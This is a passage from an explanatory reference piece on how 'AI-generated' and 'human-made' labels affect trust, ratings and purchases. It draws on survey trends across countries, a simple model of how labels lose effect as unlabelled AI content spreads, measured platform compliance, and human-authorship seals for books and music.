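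The reason for using AI also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to an AI-made news image when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money. With either reason, people still trusted the publisher somewhat less than when it used real photographs.

On Kickstarter, doubts about quality are hard to separate from dislike of the process. Wang and Liang found that disclosing heavier AI use made creators seem less competent, which is a doubt about the quality of a product backers can't yet inspect. But their experiments didn't measure whether people objected to AI for other reasons, such as its effect on illustrators' jobs. None of these studies measured believed quality and dislike of the process on the same scale, so any percentage split would be a guess. Doubts about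 quality probably explain most of the gap for factual news, while dislike of the process probably explains most of it for personal messages. Paintings may be closer to personal messages.

### When the label is the only clue

Most of these experiments remove the other clues that people normally use. Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names and left out likes and comments, so that only the label could affect the result. As in the country-of-origin experiments, this probably makes the label's effect look larger than it is. The newsletter experiment kept the name of a real, respected news site and found that the label had no effect on sign-ups.

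The losses on Kickstarter and in the advertising field test don't fit that pattern, because the effects were large even though people had other information. This may be partly because backers and people who see adverts have to decide before they can try the product. The laboratory figures may even be too low for things that people must pay for before they can see them.

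## Are people growing more or less averse to AI-made work?

Americans are warier of AI in general than they were in 2021. Most of the change happened by the summer of 2023, and average wariness has barely changed since, although many more people now use AI. Europeans also tend to be wary, while people in much of Asia and Latin America are more hopeful.

These surveys ask about AI as a whole, so they don't show what people think of an AI-made article or picture. The label gap could shrink while general opinion gets worse. Gallup polls in the United States give a hint of this. Between 2023 and 2026, Americans became a little less likely to say that AI does various tasks worse than people, but the share who said it does more harm than good stayed about the same.

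### American opinion since 2021

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. These are the percentages who were more concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026):

| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
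|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Over the same period the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they were. This probably doesn't matter much, because the 14-point jump came between two later surveys that used the same wording (Pew Research Center, 2026). The first of these began about two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

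Average concern has been flat since 2023 because two age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The sample for each age group is fairly small, but changes of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. A label could therefore be putting off younger people more and older people less, and the average label gap would show neither change.

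*Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, in Gallup's surveys with Bentley University. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The surveys up to 2025 alone would have suggested that Americans were getting used to AI.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys with random samples and found more negative than positive answers in each. The size of the majority depends on the answers offered. Only 9% were positive in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which both offered a middle answer, but 34% were in a Quinnipiac University poll. Roser also notes that the ratio of concerned to excited people in Pew's surveys rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to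 one in 2026. It had already reached five to one by 2023, so the ratio isn't evidence that opinion has worsened recently.

A newer poll comes from the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with researchers at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026, 64% of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). One poll can't show a trend, and someone could think AI is developing too fast because its work is so good.

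### Opinion in other countries

People outside the United States are, on the whole, more hopeful about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents a Microsoft-commissioned Gallup survey of 37 countries. Positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

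Diego-Rosell told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that Britain, the Netherlands, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and Malta all ranked near the top for worry, and that he had not seen results for France or Germany. People in the six countries evidently feel hope as well as worry, since none of the six was among the three countries where negative feelings outweighed positive ones. It is fair to call them wary, but "hostile" would go too far.

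Another survey, by Pew in 37 countries, found that concern about AI was growing in some places and was especially widespread in rich countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea.

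The longest international series comes from the polling company Ipsos, which has run an annual survey since 2022. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and people in Europe and North America were more likely to feel nervous. (Brazil, one of the most concerned countries in Pew's survey, is an awkward case. Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, and Pew about AI in daily life, which may explain some of the difference.)

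Ipsos says that attitudes to AI haven't shifted much since a sudden change between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. Pew's American figures match this. Ipsos presents near-equal numbers of excited and nervous people as the main finding of 2026, but the numbers were just as close a year earlier, when *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found that 52% were excited and 53% nervous across 30 countries.

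Attitudes to AI have improved by some measures. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of its annual AI report, records that the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Nervousness also rose. People can evidently find AI both more useful and more unsettling, and the effect of an "AI-generated" label depends on which of these feelings it brings to mind.

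### Does using AI make people less wary?

The share of Americans who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, and the share who used it every day rose from 14% to 21%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, although more of them expected AI to harm society than to help it.

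People who use AI are less worried about it than people who don't. In a March 2026 YouGov (2026) poll, 47% of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with about 60% of those who had never used it. Gallup found across its 37 countries that frequent users generally trusted AI's results more and felt more positive about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that in Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often.

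People who already trust AI are more willing to try it, so we can't conclude that experience calms people. Diego-Rosell called the direction of causation "the biggest unanswered question" in Gallup's data. Using AI doesn't remove worry, since 68% of daily users in the United States told Gallup that they were worried, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

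American opinion of AI hasn't improved as use has grown, but a rough calculation suggests that even if experience does calm people, the improvement would be hard to see. Suppose, as in NORC's last survey, that 38% of adults never use AI, and that 60% of them expect negative effects. For the average across all adults to be 47%, about 39% of users must expect them too, 21 points fewer than non-users. If using AI caused that whole difference, turning another 13% of adults into users, as happened in 2025, would lower the national figure by less than three points. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the difference must come from people who already liked AI starting to use it sooner, and the margin of error when comparing two of Pew's surveys is about two and a half points.

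So flat opinion doesn't prove that experience has no effect. The trend among young adults is a better reason to doubt that experience calms people. Most young adults say they use chatbots, yet their concern has risen every year since 2024. Gallup also found that familiarity with AI and negative opinions of it had both grown in every age group. If experience does calm young adults, something else has outweighed that effect.

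### Does the label gap follow opinion?

The experiments on British news readers, German Instagram users and American chatbot users each measured the label's effect once, so they can't show whether it is growing or shrinking. Repeating one of them every year or two, with the same article and label and a new sample from the same population, would test this directly.

Measuring a change in the label gap between two years takes many more people than measuring the gap once. With 800 people in each group, the margin of error is 0.1 for one year's gap but about 0.14 for the difference between two years' gaps. A change from −0.2 to −0.1, enough to make a warning nearly meaningless, could easily go undetected. Reducing the margin for the difference to 0.1 takes around 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 over the two years.

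Keeping the material the same also causes a problem, because an AI picture that fooled people in 2022 might look obviously artificial in 2026. The group without a label would then rate it lower too, and the gap between the groups would shrink even if nobody had grown fonder of AI. Using a newer picture avoids this but changes what people are judging. An ordinary piece of factual text is probably the best choice because it dates more slowly.

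Pooling experiments from different years would be easier, but smaller gaps in the later ones might not mean that aversion has fallen, because the experiments differ in much more than their dates. If early studies mostly used paintings and later ones mostly used news articles, the average gap could fall because people object less to AI in news than in art. The pooled country-of-origin studies have the same weakness.

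Comparing countries would give an answer sooner than waiting for opinion to change. Researchers could run the same experiment in South Korea and Italy, where opinions of AI differ greatly, and see whether the label does more damage in Italy. Because the two countries also differ in trust in the press and in the labels people are used to, it would be better to compare several countries with favourable opinions of AI and several with unfavourable ones. The car-sales experiment, run on an Asian website, provides a little evidence from a region more optimistic about AI. Its results were mixed, although that optimism might lead one to expect clearly favourable ones.

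A single experiment can also compare the label gap among frequent users and non-users. As with the surveys, it is unclear whether use causes any difference, since frequent users differ from other people in many ways. The British news experiment avoided this problem by randomly choosing who would first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the label did less damage among those who read the explanation. Years of using a chatbot may not have the same effect, because users also learn about AI's mistakes.

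### Why people can fear AI more and think better of its work

People's general attitudes to AI cover many things unrelated to the quality of a particular article. In a Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Only 27% told Gallup they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Someone can have both worries and still think an AI-written recipe is good.

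As AI improves, people can also come to think better of its work but worse of AI in general. Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 how well AI does various tasks compared with people. The share who said it does worse fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of the people who changed their minds now think AI does these things about as well as people, not better. Over the past year, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% to 79%. Someone who decides that AI drives as well as a person has reason to think better of self-driving cars and to worry more about drivers' jobs.

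This is the best available evidence that the perceived quality gap is narrowing, but it is limited. The changes over three years are small, and more people still rated AI below humans than above them on every task. None of the tasks was writing an article or making a picture. The closest was helping students with homework, where the share who said AI does better than people rose from 26% to 29%. We may learn little about people's opinions of AI writing or pictures from their opinions of AI at tasks such as driving.

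Process dislike may be growing meanwhile. Suppose that doubts about quality lower the rating of a labelled picture by 0.15 standard deviations and process dislike lowers it by another 0.10, so that the label gap is −0.25. If doubts about quality fell to 0.10 while process dislike rose to 0.15, the gap would still be −0.25. An opinion survey might then show growing hostility and a survey about AI's abilities growing respect, while the label did exactly as much damage as before. (The numbers are invented.)

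The opposite combination is also possible. Some people told Gallup that they felt positive about AI but didn't trust its results. They might welcome AI in general and still rate a labelled news article lower because they doubt its accuracy.

General opinion of AI probably still has some effect on how people interpret the label. Those who have seen little of AI's work could rely on that opinion to judge a labelled piece, just as a country's overall image acts as a halo for its products.

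Young adults' attitudes are the most worrying for anyone who hopes the label will lose its stigma. According to Pew, adults under 30 largely think AI will make creativity and human connection scarcer, and those who use chatbots are as likely to say the tools hurt their own creativity as help it. Better AI-made pictures would do little to address these concerns and might strengthen them.

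## What happens to the label when much content is AI-made and much of it goes unlabelled?

A label's effect can shrink even if nobody's opinion of AI changes. An "AI-generated" label lowers the rating of a picture only if people would otherwise have thought a human made it. As AI pictures multiply and many go unlabelled, people have more reason to suspect that any picture is AI-made, so the label adds less to what they already assumed.

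So far this dilution is probably small in newspapers, scientific papers and music. It may already be large for new web articles, since AI seems to write about half of them.

### A simple model

The model below was made for this reference and does not come from any study. It has four quantities:

- p is the share of items that AI made.
- c is the compliance rate. Here it covers all AI-made items, including any the law exempts, because a viewer can't tell an exempt item from one whose maker broke the rule.
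- g is the believed quality gap, which is negative if people think AI work is worse.
- t is process dislike, the number of points people take off because AI was involved.

One standard deviation in ratings is 100 points, and a label gap between −10 and +10 points counts as noise. The model assumes that people notice labels, know p and c, and can't tell AI work from human work by looking. It also assumes that nobody labels human work as AI-made, and that labelled and unlabelled AI items are equally good.

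Unlabelled items are a mixture:

- human-made items = 1 − p
- AI-made items without a label = p × (1 − c)
- all unlabelled items = (1 − p) + p × (1 − c) = 1 − pc
- chance that an unlabelled item is human-made = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pc)

Call that chance q, and let h be the rating of an item that people know to be human-made. Then:

- rating with the label = h + (g − t)
- rating without the label = h + (1 − q) × (g − t)
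- label gap = (g − t) − (1 − q) × (g − t) = q × (g − t)

Written out in full:

label gap = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pc) × (g − t)

Suppose AI makes half of all pictures and 40% of those carry a label. Of every 100 pictures, 50 are human-made, 20 are labelled AI pictures and 30 are unlabelled AI pictures. An unlabelled picture therefore has a 62.5% chance (50 in 80) of being human-made. If people think AI pictures are 10 points worse and take off another 10 because AI made them, the label gap is 0.625 × −20 = −12.5, so the label acts as a mild warning.

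Now let AI make 90% of pictures. Only 10 of the 64 unlabelled pictures are human-made, so the gap shrinks to −3.1, although people dislike AI pictures as much as before. Other combinations give these results:

| p | c | g | t | Label gap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −10 | 10 | −12.5 | Warning |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −10 | 10 | −3.1 | Noise |
| 0.9 | 1 | −10 | 10 | −20 | Warning |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | +5 | 10 | −3.1 | Noise |
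| 0.5 | 0.4 | +5 | 0 | +3.1 | Noise, though positive |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | +20 | 0 | +12.5 | Endorsement |

With full compliance, q is 1 however much AI work there is, so the gap keeps its full size. Poor compliance can shrink the gap but can't reverse it, because q is never negative. The gap is positive only when g is greater than t, and with these values of p and c, g must exceed t by 16 points before the label counts as an endorsement.

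Compliance matters much more when AI-made content is common. If AI makes 10% of items, a label keeps about 90% of its effect even when hardly anyone applies it. If AI makes 90%, compliance has to reach about 89% for the label to keep half its effect.

The second and fourth rows of the table have the same gap for different reasons. In one, AI work has become very common in the market. In the other, people have come to think AI work is better than human work but still dislike how it is made. An experiment that measured only the label gap could not distinguish the two cases, so researchers should also ask people how likely an unlabelled item is to be AI-made.

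The shrinking gap between labelled and unlabelled pictures doesn't help human artists, because it comes from people rating unlabelled pictures lower, including human-made ones. In the example, an unlabelled picture rates 7.5 points below one known to be human-made when AI makes half of all pictures, and 17 points below when it makes 90%.

### How much content AI makes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate for text. The researchers ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the researchers estimated both kinds of error, partly from pages older than ChatGPT, and corrected for them. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year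 since January 2025, and at that rate it would pass half in late 2029.

The share varied widely by language and type of site. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com sites but 6% on .gov sites.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors but found a much lower figure. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. The researchers counted pages that AI had written or substantially edited and did not correct for AI text that the detector missed, which probably explains much of the difference. Among pages published since ChatGPT came out, the share was over a third.

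The share of AI-made content is highest in new material. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports an estimate by the search-marketing firm Graphite that AI has written about half of new online articles since January 2025. Graphite also found that people had written 86% of the articles that appear in Google Search, so AI text makes up a much smaller share of what readers find through search than of what is published.

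Readers who rely on a chatbot may see more AI-generated content. *RAG Collapse* (2026) estimates that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 were AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January.

In music, the gap between what is uploaded and what people listen to is even wider. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the French streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so people may hear more of them on other services.

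There seems to be no estimate for pictures and video as good as the one for text. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites a June 2025 audit in which about a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok contained AI-made material.

### How much of it carries a label

*Drowning in AI Slop* also reports the most recent measurements of compliance on social media. In September 2026 its researchers made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram did best with 14 of 17, and X worst with 7 of 17.

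Posts already in circulation carried labels less often than the test uploads. The researchers examined 500 posts by hand, most of them found by searching for words such as "flood" and "war". Those searches turned up 43 deepfakes, as the EU defines them, and only 14 (33%) carried a platform's label. One likely reason for the gap is that nearly all the test uploads still contained the hidden marks that platforms look for. The marks are easily lost, and the researchers found that platforms strip most of them from files that people download.

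Compliance seems to be improving. In Indicator's first test, in October 2025, five platforms together labelled 169 of 516 posts. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a later upload test in which LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of AI posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram had labelled 15 of 105 posts before its much better result in September, although the tests used different tools and the September one was tiny. All the tests took place before the EU's grace period for hidden marks ended.

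Disclosure is far rarer in text. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran a detector on 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9% as wholly or partly written by AI. Of the 200 flagged articles they then read, only 7 disclosed the use of AI. Most of these newspapers had no public policy on AI, so most were not breaking a published rule of their own.

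Many scientific journals do have such a rule, and it has made little visible difference. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found AI policies at about 70% of 5,114 journals, nearly all of them requiring disclosure. Yet only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed help with writing. By early 2025 disclosure had risen to about one for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use. These figures may understate compliance, because He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements, and a few journals ask for the disclosure in a cover letter or submission form. Readers never see those disclosures, so they can't affect the label gap.

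Putting these measurements into the formula shows how much of the full label gap (g − t) would survive if people knew the true shares:

| Field | p | c | Share of the gap that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| American newspaper articles, 2025 | 9% | 3.5% | 91% |
| Scientific papers, early 2025 | about 17% | 2.5% | 83% |
| Deepfakes in searches for risky topics, 2026 | 11% | 33% | 92% |
| New web articles | about 50% | 3.5% (assumed) | 51% |
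| Streams on Deezer | 1–3% | high | at least 97% |

The 17% is the 0.43% of papers that disclosed AI use, multiplied by 40. Nobody has measured compliance for web articles, so that row uses the newspapers' rate. Deezer labels tracks with its own detector and doesn't rely on uploaders, but AI tracks get so few streams that the gap would remain even if Deezer labelled none of them.

With a full gap of −20 points, the label would still be a warning in every row, though only just for web articles.

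### What people believe about unlabelled items

The formula depends on what people believe the shares are, and they don't know the true ones. Listeners seem to underestimate AI music. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, Deezer (2026) found that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-made music. Nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one fully AI-made track.

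Many libraries can contain AI music even when only a small share of all music is AI-made. If 1% of tracks were AI-made and spread at random, a library of 85 tracks would have a 57% chance of containing at least one. But listeners who think there is none will assume every unlabelled song is human-made, so a label on a song should have nearly its full effect.

With pictures, people may err in the other direction. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied a Reddit forum whose members judge whether pictures and videos are real. They were right on 72% of the posts with a known answer. Their mistakes leaned towards calling real material AI-made, and this bias grew over the year. People who join such a forum are probably more suspicious than most, but in the British newsletter experiment, nearly half of those who saw a real, uncredited photograph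 thought it was AI-made.

The gaps measured in published experiments may therefore already be too small. If half of the people in an unlabelled group suspect AI, and everyone in the labelled group believes the label, a measured gap of −0.2 standard deviations implies a gap of about −0.4 if nobody in the unlabelled group suspected AI. Some people also overlook labels, which shrinks the measured gap further.

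### Who applies the label

The model assumes that labelled AI work is no better or worse than unlabelled AI work. But careful creators may be more willing to label, in which case the label would also be a sign of care. Suppose that people have learned this and rate labelled AI pictures only 4 points below human ones for quality, and unlabelled AI pictures 14 points below. With 40% compliance the average is still −10. The opposite can happen too, for example under the European rule for text, which exempts edited articles. The last row reverses the pattern, with labelled work at −16 and unlabelled at −6. Process dislike is 10 points throughout:

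| Which AI work carries the label | Gap when p = 0.5 | Gap when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | −12.5 | −3.1 |
| Better than average | −5 | +6.3 |
| Worse than average | −20 | −12.5 |

When careful creators do the labelling, the gap can turn positive even though people still think AI work is worse and dislike how it was made. In the flooded market, a quality difference of 15 points instead of 10 would make the label an endorsement. So the rule that g must exceed t holds only if labelled AI work is typical of AI work. If most labelled work is poor, the label remains a warning however common AI becomes.

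No study seems to have compared the quality of labelled and unlabelled AI work. *Drowning in AI Slop* found far more labels on posts that turned up in searches for AI-related words such as "madewithai", which suggests that creators who are open about AI in one way are open in others. But those creators don't necessarily take more care over their work, and people would have to notice any difference in quality before they took the label as a sign of it.

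### False labels

Platforms that rely on detectors will sometimes label human work by mistake. When AI work is rare, even a low error rate greatly weakens the label. If AI makes 10% of items, and platforms label 40% of those and 2% of human items, then nearly a third of labelled items are human-made. The label has 63% of its full effect, compared with 94% if there were no mistakes. When AI makes 90% of items, the same error rate barely matters.

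The best detectors seem to wrongly flag far less than 2% of human-written news. Russell and colleagues cite a test in which theirs wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. But Visokay and colleagues found that error rates vary with the kind of website, and a single mistake can harm the writer. They mention the Caine Prize for African Writing, which put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. YouTube, which introduced its own detection system in May 2026, lets creators remove labels based only on that system.

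### Why creators hide AI use

Some creators leave the label off because it reduces their audience. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* warns organisations to expect this drop in the short term. He and Bu suggest that scientists fear others will doubt their originality, and that many are unsure what they have to disclose.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model the decision. A creator can work without AI, use AI and say so, or use AI and hide it. Viewers value labelled AI work at some fraction of its quality, and this fraction varies between creators because their audiences differ. The platform catches hidden AI use with a certain probability. Viewers then discount the work further for the concealment, and the platform may also impose a penalty. Without a penalty, hiding pays if:

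fraction of value kept with a label < (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − detection rate × trust factor)

The trust factor is the share of the labelled value that a work keeps after viewers learn that its creator hid the use of AI. In the paper's example, the detection rate is 0.6 and the trust factor is 0.8, so creators do better by hiding AI use unless labelled work keeps at least 77% of the value it would have without a label. On those figures, a Kickstarter creator who expects to raise 40% less after disclosing AI use would do better to hide it.

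Creators therefore divide into three groups. Those whose audiences most dislike AI avoid it, those with the most tolerant audiences use it openly, and those in between hide it. As AI improves, more creators find it worth using, and the platform's most profitable penalty for hiding it falls, eventually to zero, because strict enforcement would drive away or devalue content the platform profits from. This result applies to platforms that set their own penalties, and governments can fine people for reasons other than profit. But the EU's duty to disclose deepfakes does not cover people who post in a personal, non-professional capacity, so whether much of the content on social media is labelled depends on the platforms' own rules.

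Wu and colleagues assume that viewers take unlabelled work at full value. If viewers instead grow suspicious of everything unlabelled, as in the model above, creators gain less by leaving the label off. With 40% compliance, they gain 12.5 points when AI makes half of all pictures but only 3.1 when it makes 90%. As the gain shrinks, compliance could rise, but that would restore part of the label gap and some of the reason to hide the use of AI, so compliance might settle somewhere in the middle. A smaller penalty from viewers would not lead creators to add the label if they leave it off because they can't be bothered or don't know the rule.

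## Do producers choose to advertise AI or human origin?

Sellers usually display a mark only if they expect it to help them, so voluntary use is an early sign of what a mark means, as it was when German makers added their names to their goods. In books, music and advertising, sellers increasingly advertise that people made the work. Sellers of gadgets, software and services often advertise AI instead. Buyers probably do not pay much more because of either claim. In the best experiment so far, people paying for computer games offered about the same whether or not they knew who had designed them. In other experiments, the words "artificial intelligence" in a product description mostly put buyers off.

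### Books

The best-developed human-made mark is "Human Authored", a seal that writers can put on a book's cover. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, started it for members in January 2025 and opened it to anyone with a book published in the United States in March 2026. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles (Publishers Weekly, 2026). The British Society of Authors launched its version the same month, and within six months over 1,400 authors had registered more than 2,000 books (Dillon, *Human Authored*, 2026). The Writers' Union of Canada opened a scheme to its almost 3,000 members in November (Entangled Text, *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels*, 2026).

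The seal covers a book's wording. People must have written the text, apart from a very small amount such as a spell-checker's corrections, but authors may use AI for research and brainstorming, so the seal does not mean that no AI was used. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* is stricter than the formal definition and treats a book whose plot and characters came from AI as outside the spirit of the scheme, even if a person wrote every sentence.

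The Guild doesn't test the text, because it knows of no reliable test. Authors sign an agreement and prove their identity, and non-members pay $10 a title. Each title gets a number that readers can look up, and the Guild can sue for trademark infringement if anyone misuses the seal. Authors also need special permission to certify more than ten titles a year (Authors Guild). These rules should stop someone who publishes hundreds of AI-written books under invented names, but they would do little about an established novelist who secretly has a chatbot write three chapters.

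Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers decided an AI-free sticker was unworkable and instead wrote a duty to disclose AI use into a model contract, while Belgian publishers are still considering a mark. Looser schemes include the website human made.it, which lets creators award themselves a badge and has a form for reporting misuse.

The number of authors who have joined is weak evidence that the seal sells books. The seal costs so little that a few extra sales would cover it, and many authors seem to join on principle. The Society of Authors also uses its scheme to press the British government for compulsory AI labels. The Guild says it would rather see labels on AI-written books and offers the seal in the meantime.

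### Music, film and advertising

*El sello de calidad que crece ante el avance de la IA* (Hecker, 2026) reports that certificates of human origin are also multiplying in film, music and advertising. The widest-reaching mark in music is the "Verified by Spotify" badge. To earn it, artists must follow the platform's rules, show signs of being a real person, such as concert dates, and have listeners who seek them out over a sustained period. Profiles that mainly represent AI artists don't qualify. Spotify says the badge covers more than 99% of the artists its listeners search for. But the badge certifies who the artist is, so a verified singer can still use AI to make a song.

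Some independent musicians call their work "Human-First", a term anyone can use without approval. Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the music company HeartMuLa, argues in the Hypebot guest article *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) that the claim is worthless as a signal until a neutral party defines it. She suggests that the distributors who deliver recordings to streaming services should ask artists exactly what AI did, so that a false answer would breach a contract. Another Hypebot guest article, *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), calls for independent certification.

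Big brands also advertise human origin. Harrison (2025), in *A backlash against AI imagery in ads may have begun*, lists campaigns by Heineken, Polaroid and Cadbury, and notes that the closing credits of Apple's series *Pluribus* include the phrase "Made by Humans". Dove has promised never to use AI to represent real bodies, according to *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on the creative economy. An advertising campaign costs far more than a badge, so these companies presumably expect the claim to help them. Polaroid has an additional reason, because it sells analogue cameras and can advertise them by mocking AI.

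### Whether buyers pay more for human work

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. But shoppers may not pay the premium they say they would in surveys, as with food free of engineered ingredients.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested the claim with real money. Participants redesigned simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. For comparison, an AI redesigned the same games without human help. Buyers then named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the plain original. A random draw set the actual price, so buyers gained nothing by misstating what the game was worth to them. Only some buyers knew who had designed each game.

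In the first of two rounds of buying, people offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. In the second round, games by creative professionals also did worse than the AI's. Across both rounds, buyers who didn't know whether a game was designed by AI or a human offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more. Knowing the origin therefore helped the human designers by less than a cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Buyers had noticed the origin, since they later remembered it for 93% of the games.

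The result rules out a large premium for human work but not a modest one. The paper's figures imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so human origin could be worth up to 7 cents, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. That is about the size of the label gap for British news readers.

The human-designed games were also partly AI-made. Buyers learned that a game came from "another participant who worked with an AI", so anyone who objected to AI had no AI-free game to choose. A strict human-made mark might be worth more. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far their results extend to music or books, where a few stars dominate. Buyers have little reason to care which stranger made a one-minute game, whereas readers often follow a novelist for years. Research reviewed in *Beauty Is Human* suggests that people value the effort behind a work and its connection to a particular person, and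 both should matter more for a novel.

No study seems to have compared the sales of certified books with those of similar books without the seal.

### Who advertises AI

Companies often describe products as "AI-powered", although this may lose them customers. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes tests in which the term made people less likely to want to buy all eight kinds of products and services studied. Dogan Gursoy, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2024) that people were less inclined to buy whenever a description mentioned "AI" instead of "high tech". The term reduced people's emotional trust in the product, and the negative effect was greater for products that seemed risky to buy.

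Companies may advertise AI more to appeal to investors than to customers. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) cites an estimate that start-ups that mention AI attract 15% to 50% more investment than those that don't. The effect of the word "AI" on shoppers may also have changed since 2024, now that many more people use AI.

Advertising the use of AI helps in some cases. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people were more willing to buy from a company that used an AI rather than a person to make sure it met moral standards. For one type of product, the average answers were 5.14 for the AI and 4.64 for the person, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. People's earlier attitudes to AI didn't change the result. Buyers may assume that an AI has less to gain from cheating, much as car buyers seem to have assumed that an AI had read more reviews than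 any editor could.

An AI claim can also raise expectations that the product doesn't meet. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people who used a system labelled "AI-assisted" in a pointing task expected to do better, but they did no better and found the system no easier to use. Such a label might therefore attract first-time buyers without bringing them back.

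AI companies have a different reason to publicise the software and mathematical proofs that their models produce, because they are selling the models. AI origin also raises fewer doubts here than in news, because customers can run the software and mathematicians can check the proofs.

Musicians have less reason to present themselves as AI. In August 2026, Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artists whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. Artists can declare this themselves, and Spotify reviews profiles to find those who don't. By default, Spotify doesn't recommend AI Personas to listeners who don't follow them, so artists who declare themselves AI lose listeners even if nobody minds AI music. Artists evidently find it easier to disclose that they used AI in a song than that their persona is AI-generated, since they submit tens of thousands of voluntary "AI credits" a day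 describing how they used it.

### False claims

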